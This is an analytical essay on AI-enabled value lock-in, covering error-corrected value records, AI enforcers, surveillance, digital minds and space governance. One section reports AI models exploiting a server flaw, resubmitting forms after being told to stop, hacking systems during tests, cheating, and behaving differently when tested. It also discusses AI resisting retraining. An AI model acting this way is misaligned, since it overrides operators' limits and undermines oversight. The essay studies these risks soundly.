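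Whether or not digital minds are given the vote, the decision could be hard to reverse. If they could vote, they might soon form the majority and could block any attempt to take their votes away. If they couldn't, humans would have to agree to become a minority before the rule could change.

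## What could make an outcome last for millions of years

A rule that nobody can change for a century may still be gone within a thousand years. A government with a 1% chance of falling each year lasts a century on average. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk would have to average about one in 1.4 million. The first states arose only a little over 5,000 years ago, so history has no example of a government lasting that long.

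In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make it possible for an outcome to last millions of years. A group that dominated the world could preserve a detailed record of its values, build AI systems that faithfully acted on those values, and stop anyone or anything from interfering.

### What ended past regimes

Foreign enemies ended many past regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years when it lost World War II, and Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew the Aztec Empire after about a century. Foreigners can also weaken a government just by living better. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see richer and happier societies elsewhere. A world government would face neither threat because there would be no foreign countries.

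Leaders also die, and their successors may want something else. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AGI could speed up medicine enough to stop people ageing, and AI systems wouldn't age. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer.

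New technology can change what people value and who has power. Farming brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would disappear once people had invented every important technology. It might stop mattering sooner, because a government with nearly all the world's AI and weapons could survive an invention that favoured its opponents.

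Coups and revolutions have ended many other governments. A coup usually needs soldiers or police to join it or stand aside. If loyal AI systems replaced those soldiers and police, nobody could win them over, and an uprising without their support would have little chance.

AGI would have to deal with all four causes to make governments last much longer. If each cause brought down 1% of governments a year, the average government would last about 25 years, and removing three of the causes would only raise that to 100. Finnveden and his co-authors also say their list may be incomplete.

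### Keeping an exact record

Writing passes on people's values only roughly, because later readers can't ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they think of gene editing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing a whole mind that later generations could question. It could be a copy of a human brain, or an AI that has discussed a wide range of difficult cases with the people whose values it would preserve. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

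Computers can copy such a mind exactly, and error correction can keep the copies exact. The simplest method is to store every bit several times and regularly repair any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping between checks. The majority would then be wrong about once in 3,400 checks with three copies, and about once in 2.3 billion with 11. If a mind took up a quadrillion bits and a computer checked them every year, 33 copies would leave about a one in 10,000 chance of even one lasting error in a million years.

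This calculation assumes that errors affect each copy independently. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the founders would need to spread them across continents and eventually planets. Spreading them out wouldn't protect against a hacker who could change all the copies at once.

### Getting AI to act on it

The record is useless if AI systems don't follow it. Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

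Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in needs only an easier version of alignment. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to control a superintelligence. A government that already dominated the world could ban rival AI, which would give it time for slow and expensive safety methods that a company in a race couldn't use. Lock-in could also survive some mistakes by the government's AI. For example, a system that guarded against weapons of mass destruction could misjudge borderline cases as long as it stopped every obvious one.

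Even an AI that starts with the right goals might lose them, because it has to keep learning about the world. Its goals may be as hard to separate from the rest of what it has learned as human values are. Those consist of many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which new experiences can change. If the AI's goals were instead stored in a separate file, error correction could protect them while it learned freely.

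The effect of a goal also depends on how an AI interprets the concepts in it. An AI ordered to protect humans would have to decide whether a digital copy of a person counts as human, and its answer could affect trillions of minds.

The proposed remedy is to limit the power of AI systems that have had a long time to change. For an important decision, the government would start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each one differently and compare their answers. Systems doing routine work would often be reset to a tested state. For jobs that need long experience, such as research, less experienced copies would check the work before anyone used it.

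Constantly resetting the AI systems to their original state would prevent many kinds of drift. But after a million years of change, the original mind would have to learn a great deal before it could judge anything, and learning it might change the mind's values. A very cautious government could forbid arguments that had this effect, or halt technological and social change altogether. Its values would then survive because nobody had examined them. If the AI systems were conscious, constantly resetting them might also be a terrible thing to do.

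Finnveden and his co-authors are less sure of this part of their argument than of the others. They know of no convincing reason why stable goals would be impossible, but they can't rule out every source of drift.

### Stopping interference

Toby Ord puts the chance that a natural disaster permanently ends civilisation at about one in 10,000 per century. If the risk stayed at that level, civilisation would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Machines could do better. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, and AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared. If they had factories on several planets, they could survive the loss of Earth.

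Preventing rebellion could require much more work. At the extreme, a human-level AI would watch every person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing speed of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people would have cost around $700 trillion a year, or about seven times world output. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, the cost would be under 1% of 2022 output. A price drop that large would take 12 to 39 years at past rates of decline.

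Digital minds would be harder to watch because there could be so many of them. If each one had a watcher that needed as much computing power as it did, the watchers would use half of all computing power. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that a government would have to go this far. It might only need to stop people from building very destructive weapons or leaving for places beyond its control. They are most uncertain about hacking, since a highly centralised world could have weaknesses that a divided one wouldn't.

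Because signals take hours to cross the Solar System but years to reach other stars, a single authority would be much easier to maintain here than across the galaxy. An AI near Neptune would wait eight hours for a reply from Earth. If it thought a thousand times as fast as a person, that wait would feel like 11 months, but empires in the age of sail managed distant colonies despite delays that long.

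Settlers around other stars could carry exact copies of the original values and follow agreed rules for resolving differences when they met. If they left without such copies, a government might never be able to bring them back under one authority. A government that wanted to control more than the Solar System would therefore have to act before anyone else left.

### Long lives, designed citizens and fixed beliefs

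Values could also last if the people who held them never died. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. The copies might have come to disagree, though, because a human mind cares about its own comfort and status, and two copies could want the same job.

Even a ruler who died could choose the values of the next generation by deciding what newly designed minds would want. If citizens were designed to love their government, it would not need secret police to control the hidden opposition we usually associate with dictatorships.

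Democracies could do something similar without meaning to. Max Planck thought science advances mainly because older scientists die and younger ones are open to better ideas. Moral progress may partly work the same way. If parents in 1700 could have ensured that their children shared their views, slavery might have lasted much longer. A society that gave every new mind its current moral views would pass on its moral errors too.

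People might also make their own beliefs permanent. Someone with enough control over their mind could make themselves unable to doubt their religion or leave their political party. They might do this from conviction, or because their neighbours expected it as proof of loyalty. The change could last if it included a desire never to undo it. This would matter most if these people also had power and never died.

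Concentrated power would make all these methods easier to use. It would also remove the competition that pushes governments to change, and a dictator wouldn't have to listen to opposing arguments. MacAskill fears that people who become dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictatorship would make many good futures less likely, though it wouldn't make any single future certain, because the dictator could still change their mind or give up power.

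### When nobody can take anything by force

An outcome could also last without anyone ruling everyone. Under defence-dominance, holding territory requires far fewer resources than capturing it, so even a weak owner can keep what it has. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found ways to overcome them. If defenders still had the advantage when there was nothing important left to invent, attackers would not find a new way to overcome it.

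MacAskill thinks star systems may be easier to defend than to attack. An attacking fleet would have to travel for years, and the defenders could use an entire star's energy against it. Owners might trade or give away some systems, but the first owners would still greatly influence who held them a million years later.

It is much less clear that defenders would have this advantage within the Solar System. Spacecraft can cross between neighbouring planets in months, and a laser beam can cross in minutes. All the owners would also depend on the same Sun, and one could cut another's power by shading its collectors. Defence-dominance could therefore protect the Solar System's owners from outsiders without preventing them from fighting each other.

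A divided Solar System might then need a treaty its members couldn't break. MacAskill suggests that two countries could design all their military and police AI to enforce the same agreement. Each would have to inspect the other's AI closely enough to know it had no secret orders, and nobody can do that yet.

### How a few years in power could become millions

A ruler could extend its power in stages, without a million-year plan at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can very probably hold power for ten years. It uses that decade to secure the next 20 years, and then uses those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this reaching lock-in escape velocity.

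Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk falls. MacAskill gives no failure rates, but suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period. The table compares a risk that stays at 10% in each later period with one that halves each time, to 5%, 2.5% and so on.

| Periods survived | Total time | Chance if risk stays at 10% | Chance if risk halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 90% | 90% |
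| 5 | 310 years | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,000 years | 35% | 81% |
| 17 | 1.3 million years | 17% | 81% |
| 30 | 11 billion years | 4% | 81% |

If the risk keeps halving each period, the chance of never failing is about 81%, because the later risks add up to very little. If the risk stays at 10% per period, that chance eventually falls toward zero. It falls slowly because each period is twice as long as the one before, so the risk per year still halves from one period to the next.

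The argument is therefore quite sensitive to dangers that rulers can't reduce. If one in 10,000 such governments fell each year from a cause nobody could prevent, the chance of lasting a million years would be practically zero. Better AI and settling more planets would probably remove most known dangers, but nobody can be sure they would remove all of them.

Escape velocity also means the decisive moment could come before the technology for permanent control exists. MacAskill thinks someone could already reach escape velocity, and suggests that the American Founders may have done so. Their liberal values have lasted in some form for about 250 years, and could last far longer if the US wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into institutions that AI enforces.

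MacAskill bases his estimate that the variance in the future's value will shrink by about a third this century on these mechanisms. Suppose the future were equally likely to be excellent or worthless, with nothing in between. A fall of a third would then be like learning enough to change the odds from 50:50 to about 79:21, in one direction or the other, which would be a very large change for one century. But the estimate is his overall judgement, and he doesn't calculate it from separate probabilities for each mechanism.

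### Why Karnofsky and Hanson have doubts

Karnofsky called lock-in a weak point of his series on the most important century and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He thinks technology could remove most causes of change, including death, disorder and natural disasters. Competition between societies is the exception, because two governments with perfect control at home could still attack each other.

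He sees three ways that competition might end. Whoever first developed advanced AI might quickly dominate everyone else, the main powers might agree to divide up space, or settlements might be easier to defend than to attack. If none of these happened, the hardest-working and most aggressive digital minds might gradually take over. Even that outcome could be fairly predictable, and it would last although nobody had chosen it.

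Karnofsky also describes a future in which people deliberately protect freedom and change. He argues that if events this century determine whether the result is lock-in, endless competition or lasting freedom, this could be the most important century even if the outcome is freedom. This is only partly convincing, because freedom would last only as long as the protections did, so later generations might have just as much influence.

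They would also have many chances to lose it, since an open society can close at any time and might never reopen. If the chance of permanent lock-in were 1% each century, the chance over 10,000 years would be about 63%. The accumulating risk makes eventual lock-in more likely, but it weakens the case that people alive today will decide what gets locked in.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson (2022) disputes the argument that AI would have stable values because it never dies. He points out that companies, cities and nations can last for centuries, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it stops working properly over the years. Hanson also doubts that AI will keep its values separate from everything else it learns, or that one AI will suddenly overtake the rest of the world.

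Software usually fails because the computers and programs around it change. A government that controlled all the computers could prevent that, but it would have to give up many improvements. Companies and nations also can't bring back their founders to ask what they meant. Hanson's examples therefore show that long life isn't enough to keep values stable, but they don't show that the combination of copying, resetting and control that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose would fail.

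His doubt about a takeover matters more, because most of their argument assumes that one institution already has military and economic dominance. A country would probably need a large, coordinated effort to get it. If no institution were dominant, rivals could keep inventing better AI, and none of them could reset or supervise their own systems so heavily without falling behind.

Hanson adds that a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would probably have to compete with aliens in about a billion years. That is a good reason not to say an outcome would last "forever", but it could still last millions of years. MacAskill has favoured a long period of reflection before humanity makes any permanent choices. Hanson warns that any authority strong enough to protect that reflection and limit competition could end up permanently fixing values itself.

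### How reliably AI follows its instructions today

In December 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that alignment remained unsolved and that developers couldn't guarantee their systems would always behave as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also found that many properties that help people catch misbehaving AI were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

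This matters for the plan to have AI systems supervise one another. Developers already do this, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Typically, one AI reviews another's actions and written reasoning so that it can stop the other from causing harm. If such checks are getting harder on tasks that last hours or days, we shouldn't assume they will work for a million years.

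In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed cases in which its Claude models had run commands on someone else's server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, or worked around limits on access to data. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that one model got an error from a university's analysis tool, found a security flaw on the server and used it to finish its calculations. Another was told to stop before submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

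Anthropic said the effects were minimal and attributed most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning the models worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This differs from the slow drift in values that worries Finnveden and his co-authors, but it would still be a serious fault in an AI that had to enforce a constitution, because much of a constitution limits what the government may do. An AI that treated those limits as obstacles could destroy the constitution while trying to protect it.

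Serious failures seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

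Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. If AI systems carried out a trillion tasks a year, that rate would produce more than 8,000 serious failures annually. This estimate is rough, because most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no opportunity to break into anything, and Claude did the final round of checking. But to last, an institution would need either a far lower rate or a way to keep each failure small.

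Testing can't remove this risk entirely. A disloyal AI could behave well until it saw something its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can try a model in every situation, and that models sometimes recognise tests. Some models often thought about how they were being evaluated, and the company was somewhat surprised to find that these models respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests were still informative.

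There is also evidence that developers can make AI more reliable. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan in which cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for one leading model to 62.8% for another. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* says that Anthropic is fixing training exercises that rewarded Claude for working around restrictions, and that its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in tests. The company still doubts that training alone will be enough.

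In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. That seems a fair reading of the newer evidence too. Today's AI couldn't be trusted to enforce anything for a million years. We can infer little from this about what a dominant government could build after a century of careful work, but it matters a great deal if someone tries to build such an enforcer within a few years of AGI.

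### If the enforcement is unreliable

Unreliable AI might prevent lock-in. The enforcers' values would drift, groups of them would disagree, and people could regain some influence or lose it to someone else. The founders' choices would then matter for decades or centuries before their effects faded.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a worse result is more likely if companies keep building more capable AI without learning to align it. AI systems with goals that nobody intended could end up ruling the world. Like the human founders, those systems would have to keep their goals stable and build successors that shared them. But they could start by copying themselves exactly, which humans can't do. If they succeeded, they could lock in values that nobody had chosen.

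Enforcement could also fail in a way that nobody notices until it is too late. Suppose the founders want their AI to protect democracy, but it learns only to make sure that elections take place. It might then allow a government to design citizens who always vote to keep it in power. Starting up the original AI to check for drift wouldn't help, because the original would have the same flaw, and error correction would preserve it.

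The founders could guard against this by allowing their institutions to change only through a few processes they approved of, such as a free vote or long moral reflection. Later generations could then correct the founders' mistakes. For this to work, the AI would have to let people overrule its interpretation of the rules, including what counts as a free vote.

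## Which decisions of the next few years could carry through

A choice made this decade can matter in a million years only if something passes its effects on. Such a choice might determine who owns the first self-copying factories, or the goals of the AI that enforces a constitution. Five choices could plausibly have lasting effects: how fast and in what order companies develop AI, who controls the leading systems, what goals and character developers give them, what standing digital minds receive, and what rules govern resources beyond Earth.

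MacAskill suggests actions on all five in *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay for Forethought. He says he hasn't vetted the ideas deeply and expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful.

### How fast AI develops, and in what order

The speed of AI development affects how long people have to agree on everything else. If growth were slower, a head start in space would be worth much less, and governments would have more time to negotiate over the asteroids before machines reached them.

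The heads of a few companies set the pace from day to day, but the US and Chinese governments could overrule them. Both governments might prefer a slow intelligence explosion, but each fears that the other would speed up in secret, and software is hard to police. MacAskill still thinks they could agree, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten the people now in power in both countries, and spies would probably notice cheating. Countries could also agree to limit how many chips or power stations they build each year, since factories are easier to see than software.

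Companies could build AI that checks facts, makes forecasts and helps negotiate treaties before they build AI that is extremely good at persuasion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests starting the explosion earlier. If researchers found the easy software improvements now, fewer would be left for AI to find all at once. This looks risky because it leaves less time to prepare, and nobody knows how much it would slow the explosion.

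Any company or country could end a slowdown in a day, but nobody could get back the time lost to a fast intelligence explosion. People could still revise their hurried decisions afterward, unless someone had gained the power to stop them.

### Who controls the leading systems

Whoever builds superintelligence has to decide whose orders it follows. MacAskill expects the project's governing board to have the final word by default. If superintelligent AI then did more than 99% of the world's work, the board could gradually become something like a world government. Its members might choose to hand power back, but if they kept it, their rules for voting and succession could spread to every planet their machines reached.

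Company boards, shareholders and the US government have most of the say at present. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have some too, because nobody can make the best chips without them.

MacAskill draws on work by Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize a country. The group's AI systems might be loyal to one leader instead of to institutions, they might have secret loyalties that nobody could detect, or the group might have sole access to the most powerful systems. His remedies include AI that refuses to help with coups, military AI from several suppliers, and security that limits what even a company's senior executives can do. Elections, courts and strikes can remove a would-be ruler today, but they might not work against one whose army and police were loyal machines.

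There is also an argument against spreading power out. Suppose the value of the future depends on five challenges, each scored from 0 to 1, and we multiply the scores together. If different people handle each challenge, and the scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the average result is 1/32. If one ruler handles all five and gets the same score on each, the average is 1/6, even though the average score on each challenge is a half in both cases. MacAskill finds this intriguing but thinks the record of centralised power is a reason for great care. The model also has no negative scores, so it leaves out the futures in which a bad ruler would do the most harm.

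### What goals and character developers give AI

AI companies already write documents describing how their models should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the difficult example of an AI told to obey both the US Constitution and the president. It needs guidance on what to do if an order might be unconstitutional, and on how likely a violation must be before it refuses. If that AI ran the army, its response to such an order could decide whether a coup succeeded, and therefore who later claimed Mercury.

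An AI's goals would matter even if humans lost control of it. An AI that cared about people to some degree might leave them a flourishing society on Earth and take resources only from elsewhere. MacAskill accepts that this hope is limited, because developers who failed badly enough to lose control would probably also have failed to give the AI good values.

MacAskill distinguishes value-alignment, in which an AI wants to do good, from corrigibility, in which it lets people correct it. These can conflict, since an AI with firm moral views might resist retraining. He would like AI to be uncertain about morality and keep thinking about it, but he expects companies to prefer models that are predictable and avoid controversy.

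Developers can reverse a bad choice by retraining the model, but only if they notice the fault and the model doesn't resist. Corrigibility therefore seems the safer priority for the next few years, as long as a small group doesn't control the corrections.

### What standing digital minds receive

Early decisions about digital minds could last through habit as well as law. Corporations are already legal persons, and there may soon be economic reasons to let AI agents own property and sign contracts too. Or people may get used to owning AI systems and profit too much from it to stop. Companies could train those systems to say they don't want rights, so even minds with interests of their own might never ask for any. If most inhabitants of the Solar System are digital, either practice could affect almost everyone.

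Legislatures, courts and AI companies will decide how to treat digital minds, probably country by country. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, as modest minimum standards, that any digital mind that can feel should be able to say what it wants, refuse a task for a good reason, and express a wish to leave its situation. Paying AI systems for their work might give them less reason to rebel, though granting them rights too early could make it easier for AI to take power.

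A later government could free digital minds that people owned, as earlier governments abolished slavery, but taking rights away from digital minds once they were a majority would be much harder. MacAskill thinks decisions about digital rights are less likely to become permanent than decisions about resources in space.

### What rules govern resources beyond Earth

MacAskill thinks that without an agreement, the rule could well be "seizers keepers", where whoever seizes a resource first keeps it indefinitely. Russia's territory grew about 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. Despite several political upheavals since then, Russia is still powerful, largely because of that land. An early claim to Mercury could have similar effects on a far larger scale.

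National governments are filling gaps in space law. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have followed the US in passing laws on space resources, while a UN working group on the subject moves slowly, according to 80,000 Hours. These laws could set precedents, so a rule that legislators wrote with small samples in mind might later apply to whole asteroids.

Countries could replace the rules fairly easily until the machines arrived. After that, the owners would have to agree to give up what they held, or somebody would have to take it from them.

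### The argument for waiting

People in the future will know more than we do, and they may have superintelligent advisers. That suggests making AI safe first and leaving everything else until afterwards. If AI takes over, our other decisions won't count for much, and if it doesn't, it can help our successors make better ones. Some work clearly should wait. Spending years testing possible drugs by hand will achieve little if AI can soon do the same work in a week.

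MacAskill and Moorhouse would also leave most preparation for nanotechnology and for technology that reshapes people's preferences until later, since both will probably arrive late in the explosion. But they argue against waiting if any of these is true:

- The problem will arrive before AI is good enough to help with it.
- The opportunity to deal with it will close early.
- The work will take years however good AI becomes.
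- People will agree to a solution only while they don't know who will be in the lead.
- Early work could bring AI's help sooner, improve it or make it available to more people.

Preventing an AI-assisted coup can't wait until superintelligence is available to help. The plotters could act as soon as AI was good enough for a coup, and if they succeeded, they would control the superintelligence. The choice of leaders can't wait either, because the politicians and executives in charge when AGI arrives may have taken office years earlier.

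Agreements to share power show most clearly why timing matters. Suppose the US has an 80% chance of winning the race to superintelligence and China has a 20% chance. Suppose also that each country values resources by their square root, so four times the resources are worth only twice as much. If all the resources are worth 1, racing for everything is worth 0.80 to the US on average, while a guaranteed 80% of the resources is worth 0.89. For China, racing is worth 0.20 and a guaranteed 20% is worth 0.45. Both countries should therefore want a deal to split the resources 80/20. But once the US has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is worth 0.89, so it no longer has a selfish reason to agree.

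The winner could also break an earlier promise for the same reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard, but think AI might help.

### Rules for space that expire or wait for a trigger

The argument for waiting is more convincing for space. 80,000 Hours points out that later decisions could undo today's rules, especially if AI transforms politics first. Rules written now might also be worse than rules written later. And a few powerful countries and companies dominate the negotiations, so outsiders may have little influence.

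Governments might find it easier to agree about the distant future, because they care little about resources they don't expect to use for centuries. 80,000 Hours suggests they might even vote generously on such questions to show goodwill. But a country that gave up something because it seemed worthless might want it back once it became valuable.

MacAskill proposes rules that postpone the biggest decisions. Countries could delay large-scale claims on space resources, or require international approval for them. A new treaty could also allow travel beyond the Solar System only with international agreement, a restriction that might meet little resistance because hardly anyone plans to go. If people later had better ideas, they could replace these rules without having to take resources from existing owners.

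A delay would make little difference in the long run. Twenty years is one fifty-millionth of a billion years, so even a small improvement in how people shared the Solar System would outweigh the lost time. People alive today might still miss out on cheap energy and other benefits, and a country that waited alone could lose its share to one that went ahead.

Some rules could be designed to take effect only if they become necessary. MacAskill suggests two possible triggers: the start of an intelligence explosion, and the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. He and Moorhouse propose that the first trigger apply when AI has automated half of machine-learning researchers' work. Outsiders would need reliable data from AI companies to know when that had happened, and METR's experience with Anthropic's redactions shows how difficult it could be to get.

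The other trigger depends heavily on what counts as the space economy. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and government space budgets at about $70 billion, together roughly a third of 1% of world output. Ordinary satellite services could therefore trigger the rule long before anyone mined an asteroid. If the rule counted only industry that used materials from space, a 1% threshold might come too late. An industry that doubled every year would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's present economy to all of it in less than seven years, and one that doubled every month would take less than seven months.

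MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the Earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the permanent agreements took effect four years after that. Starting with interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the US to join.

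A law that expires after twenty years may last far too long during an industrial explosion, since an industry that doubled every year would grow about a million-fold in that time. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after computers have done a certain amount of work. He acknowledges that countries might spend enormous resources competing for influence whenever a law came up for renewal. Even so, temporary rules seem better than permanent ones for questions as unsettled as AI rights and the ownership of planets.

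### What governments and companies were deciding in late 2026

The US government rejected a general slowdown. When Amodei called for one in September, President Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. Later that month, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But Trump said the US wouldn't be "putting on brakes" and claimed the US was at least a year ahead of China, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. A government that feels sure of winning has less to gain from a deal to share power. In the square-root example, agreeing to share is worth 0.09 more to the US than gambling when its chance of winning is 80%, but only about 0.02 more at 95%.

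On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. AFP's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI* has "globalist" in place of "robust", a wording that would leave more room for strict national laws. In both versions, though, Trump also opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology.

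Days earlier, the US had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to its advanced AI chips in several other countries. This may affect who controls the leading AI systems more than any declaration would, because it restricts a rival's computing power.

Trump and Xi also met in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If both countries kept to this, one person would find it harder to take power with an army of loyal machines. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides announced no major breakthrough, and a spoken understanding would be easy to abandon.

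Other countries wanted broader commitments. On 9 November, France, Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Developers who signed promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to create ways to shut the models down, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports.

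The Paris Call is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. An even bigger weakness is that the US and China, the two governments best placed to control the pace of AI development, did not sign it.

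On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The General Assembly had already established a scientific panel on AI and an annual meeting where governments discuss it in August 2025, as dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) reports. The panel and the meeting could help countries write a framework, but they can't make the US or China accept one.

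None of the reported terms covered asteroid ownership or the rights of digital minds. The most concrete decision about space that month was the FCC's approval of SpaceX's million satellites.

### Which uncertainty matters most

Multiplying the chances of the five links shows where better evidence would matter most. The numbers in this table are purely illustrative. Each chance assumes that the links above it hold. The last column shows how the overall chance changes when only that row's link moves from its low value to its high one.

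| Link | Middle value | Range | Chance that all five hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI transforms research and industry soon | 60% | 40–90% | 1.0–2.2% |
| Industry spreads through the Solar System soon after | 50% | 25–75% | 0.7–2.2% |
| Different outcomes are possible | 80% | 60–95% | 1.1–1.7% |
| The outcome lasts | 30% | 5–70% | 0.2–3.4% |
| Decisions now affect it in a foreseeable direction | 20% | 2–60% | 0.1–4.3% |

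With the middle values, the overall chance is about 1.4%. If AI were certain to transform industry soon, the chance would rise only to 2.4%. The last link affects the result most, because its high value is 30 times its low one. On these numbers, learning whether early rules and choices usually have their intended effects would be more useful than a better forecast of when AGI will arrive.

Someone with different ranges could reach a different conclusion. For example, someone confident that temporary space treaties would help might worry more about whether any outcome would last. But forecasts of AGI can't be the main uncertainty for anyone who thinks it will probably come soon, because a 60% chance can rise to at most 100%, which is less than double.

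### Important decisions and personal influence

Even if a decision would shape the whole Solar System, one person may have little chance of affecting it. Suppose a space treaty were the most important thing governments did this century, but a junior diplomat had only a one-in-a-million chance of changing its terms. The diplomat might do more good by working on a less important decision that a single adviser could change.

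The number of people already working on a problem also matters. 80,000 Hours estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, and that fewer than five research it with the very long term in mind. A newcomer could therefore become one of the few experts a government might consult. But the field may be so small partly because governments have shown little interest in such advice.

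Some people will also lose their influence before the important decisions are made. Machine-learning researchers can still put pressure on a reckless company by refusing to work for it, but they won't be able to once AI can do their jobs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a union so that they can refuse together.

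## Whether the outcome would be much the same whatever we choose

In the long run, the Solar System might end up much the same with or without unions, treaties and expiry dates. Later events might undo whatever people do now, or technology might develop the same way whoever is in charge. Competition might favour one kind of settler, or careful thought might lead everyone to the same values.

### How quickly later events could erase a choice

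Suppose a country adopts a constitution that protects free speech. The constitution stops making a difference if a coup ends that protection a century later, or if a revolution would have won free speech by then anyway. In *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2023) calls both kinds of event "nullifying" and models how they reduce the value of acting now.

His example is a $1 million grant to make human extinction less likely. Its value is:

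value = p × ∫ (v_E + v_S × n(t)) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is how much the grant raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years. Civilisation is worth v_E per year on Earth and v_S per year at each settled star, and n(t) is the number of settled stars at time t. Nullifying events occur at a rate of r per year, so e^(−rt) is the chance that none has happened by time t. The model starts counting a thousand years from now.

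Tarsney deliberately chooses low figures. He assumes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing but survival for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of surviving by one percentage point. The grant pays for about 20,000 of the ten quadrillion hours they would work, so p is 2 × 10^−14. He also assumes that settlers would travel at a tenth of the speed of light and that the average star would support 300 million people.

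He compares the result with spending the same money on public health in poor countries, which he expects to provide 10,000 years of healthy life. In this table, the public health spending has a value of 1.

| Average wait for a nullifying event | Chance an effect survives a million years | Value if people settle the stars | Value if they stay in the Solar System |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | practically 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
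| 10,000 years | practically 0 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 years | 0.005% | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 million years | 37% | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 100 million years | 99% | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The rate matters so much because the number of stars civilisation can reach grows roughly with the cube of time. If an effect lasts ten times as long, civilisation can reach about a thousand times as many stars before the effect ends, so the total value rises about 10,000-fold. The rise is smaller once settlers have filled the Milky Way.

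If people stay in the Solar System, nullifying events must be more than about 80 million years apart for the grant to do better than public health. That figure assumes the Solar System never supports more people than Earth does today. If it supported a million times as many, the grant would do better even with a nullifying event every 80 years or so. At that rate, hardly any choice would still matter after a thousand years, so an action can be well worth taking even if it doesn't decide the Solar System's future.

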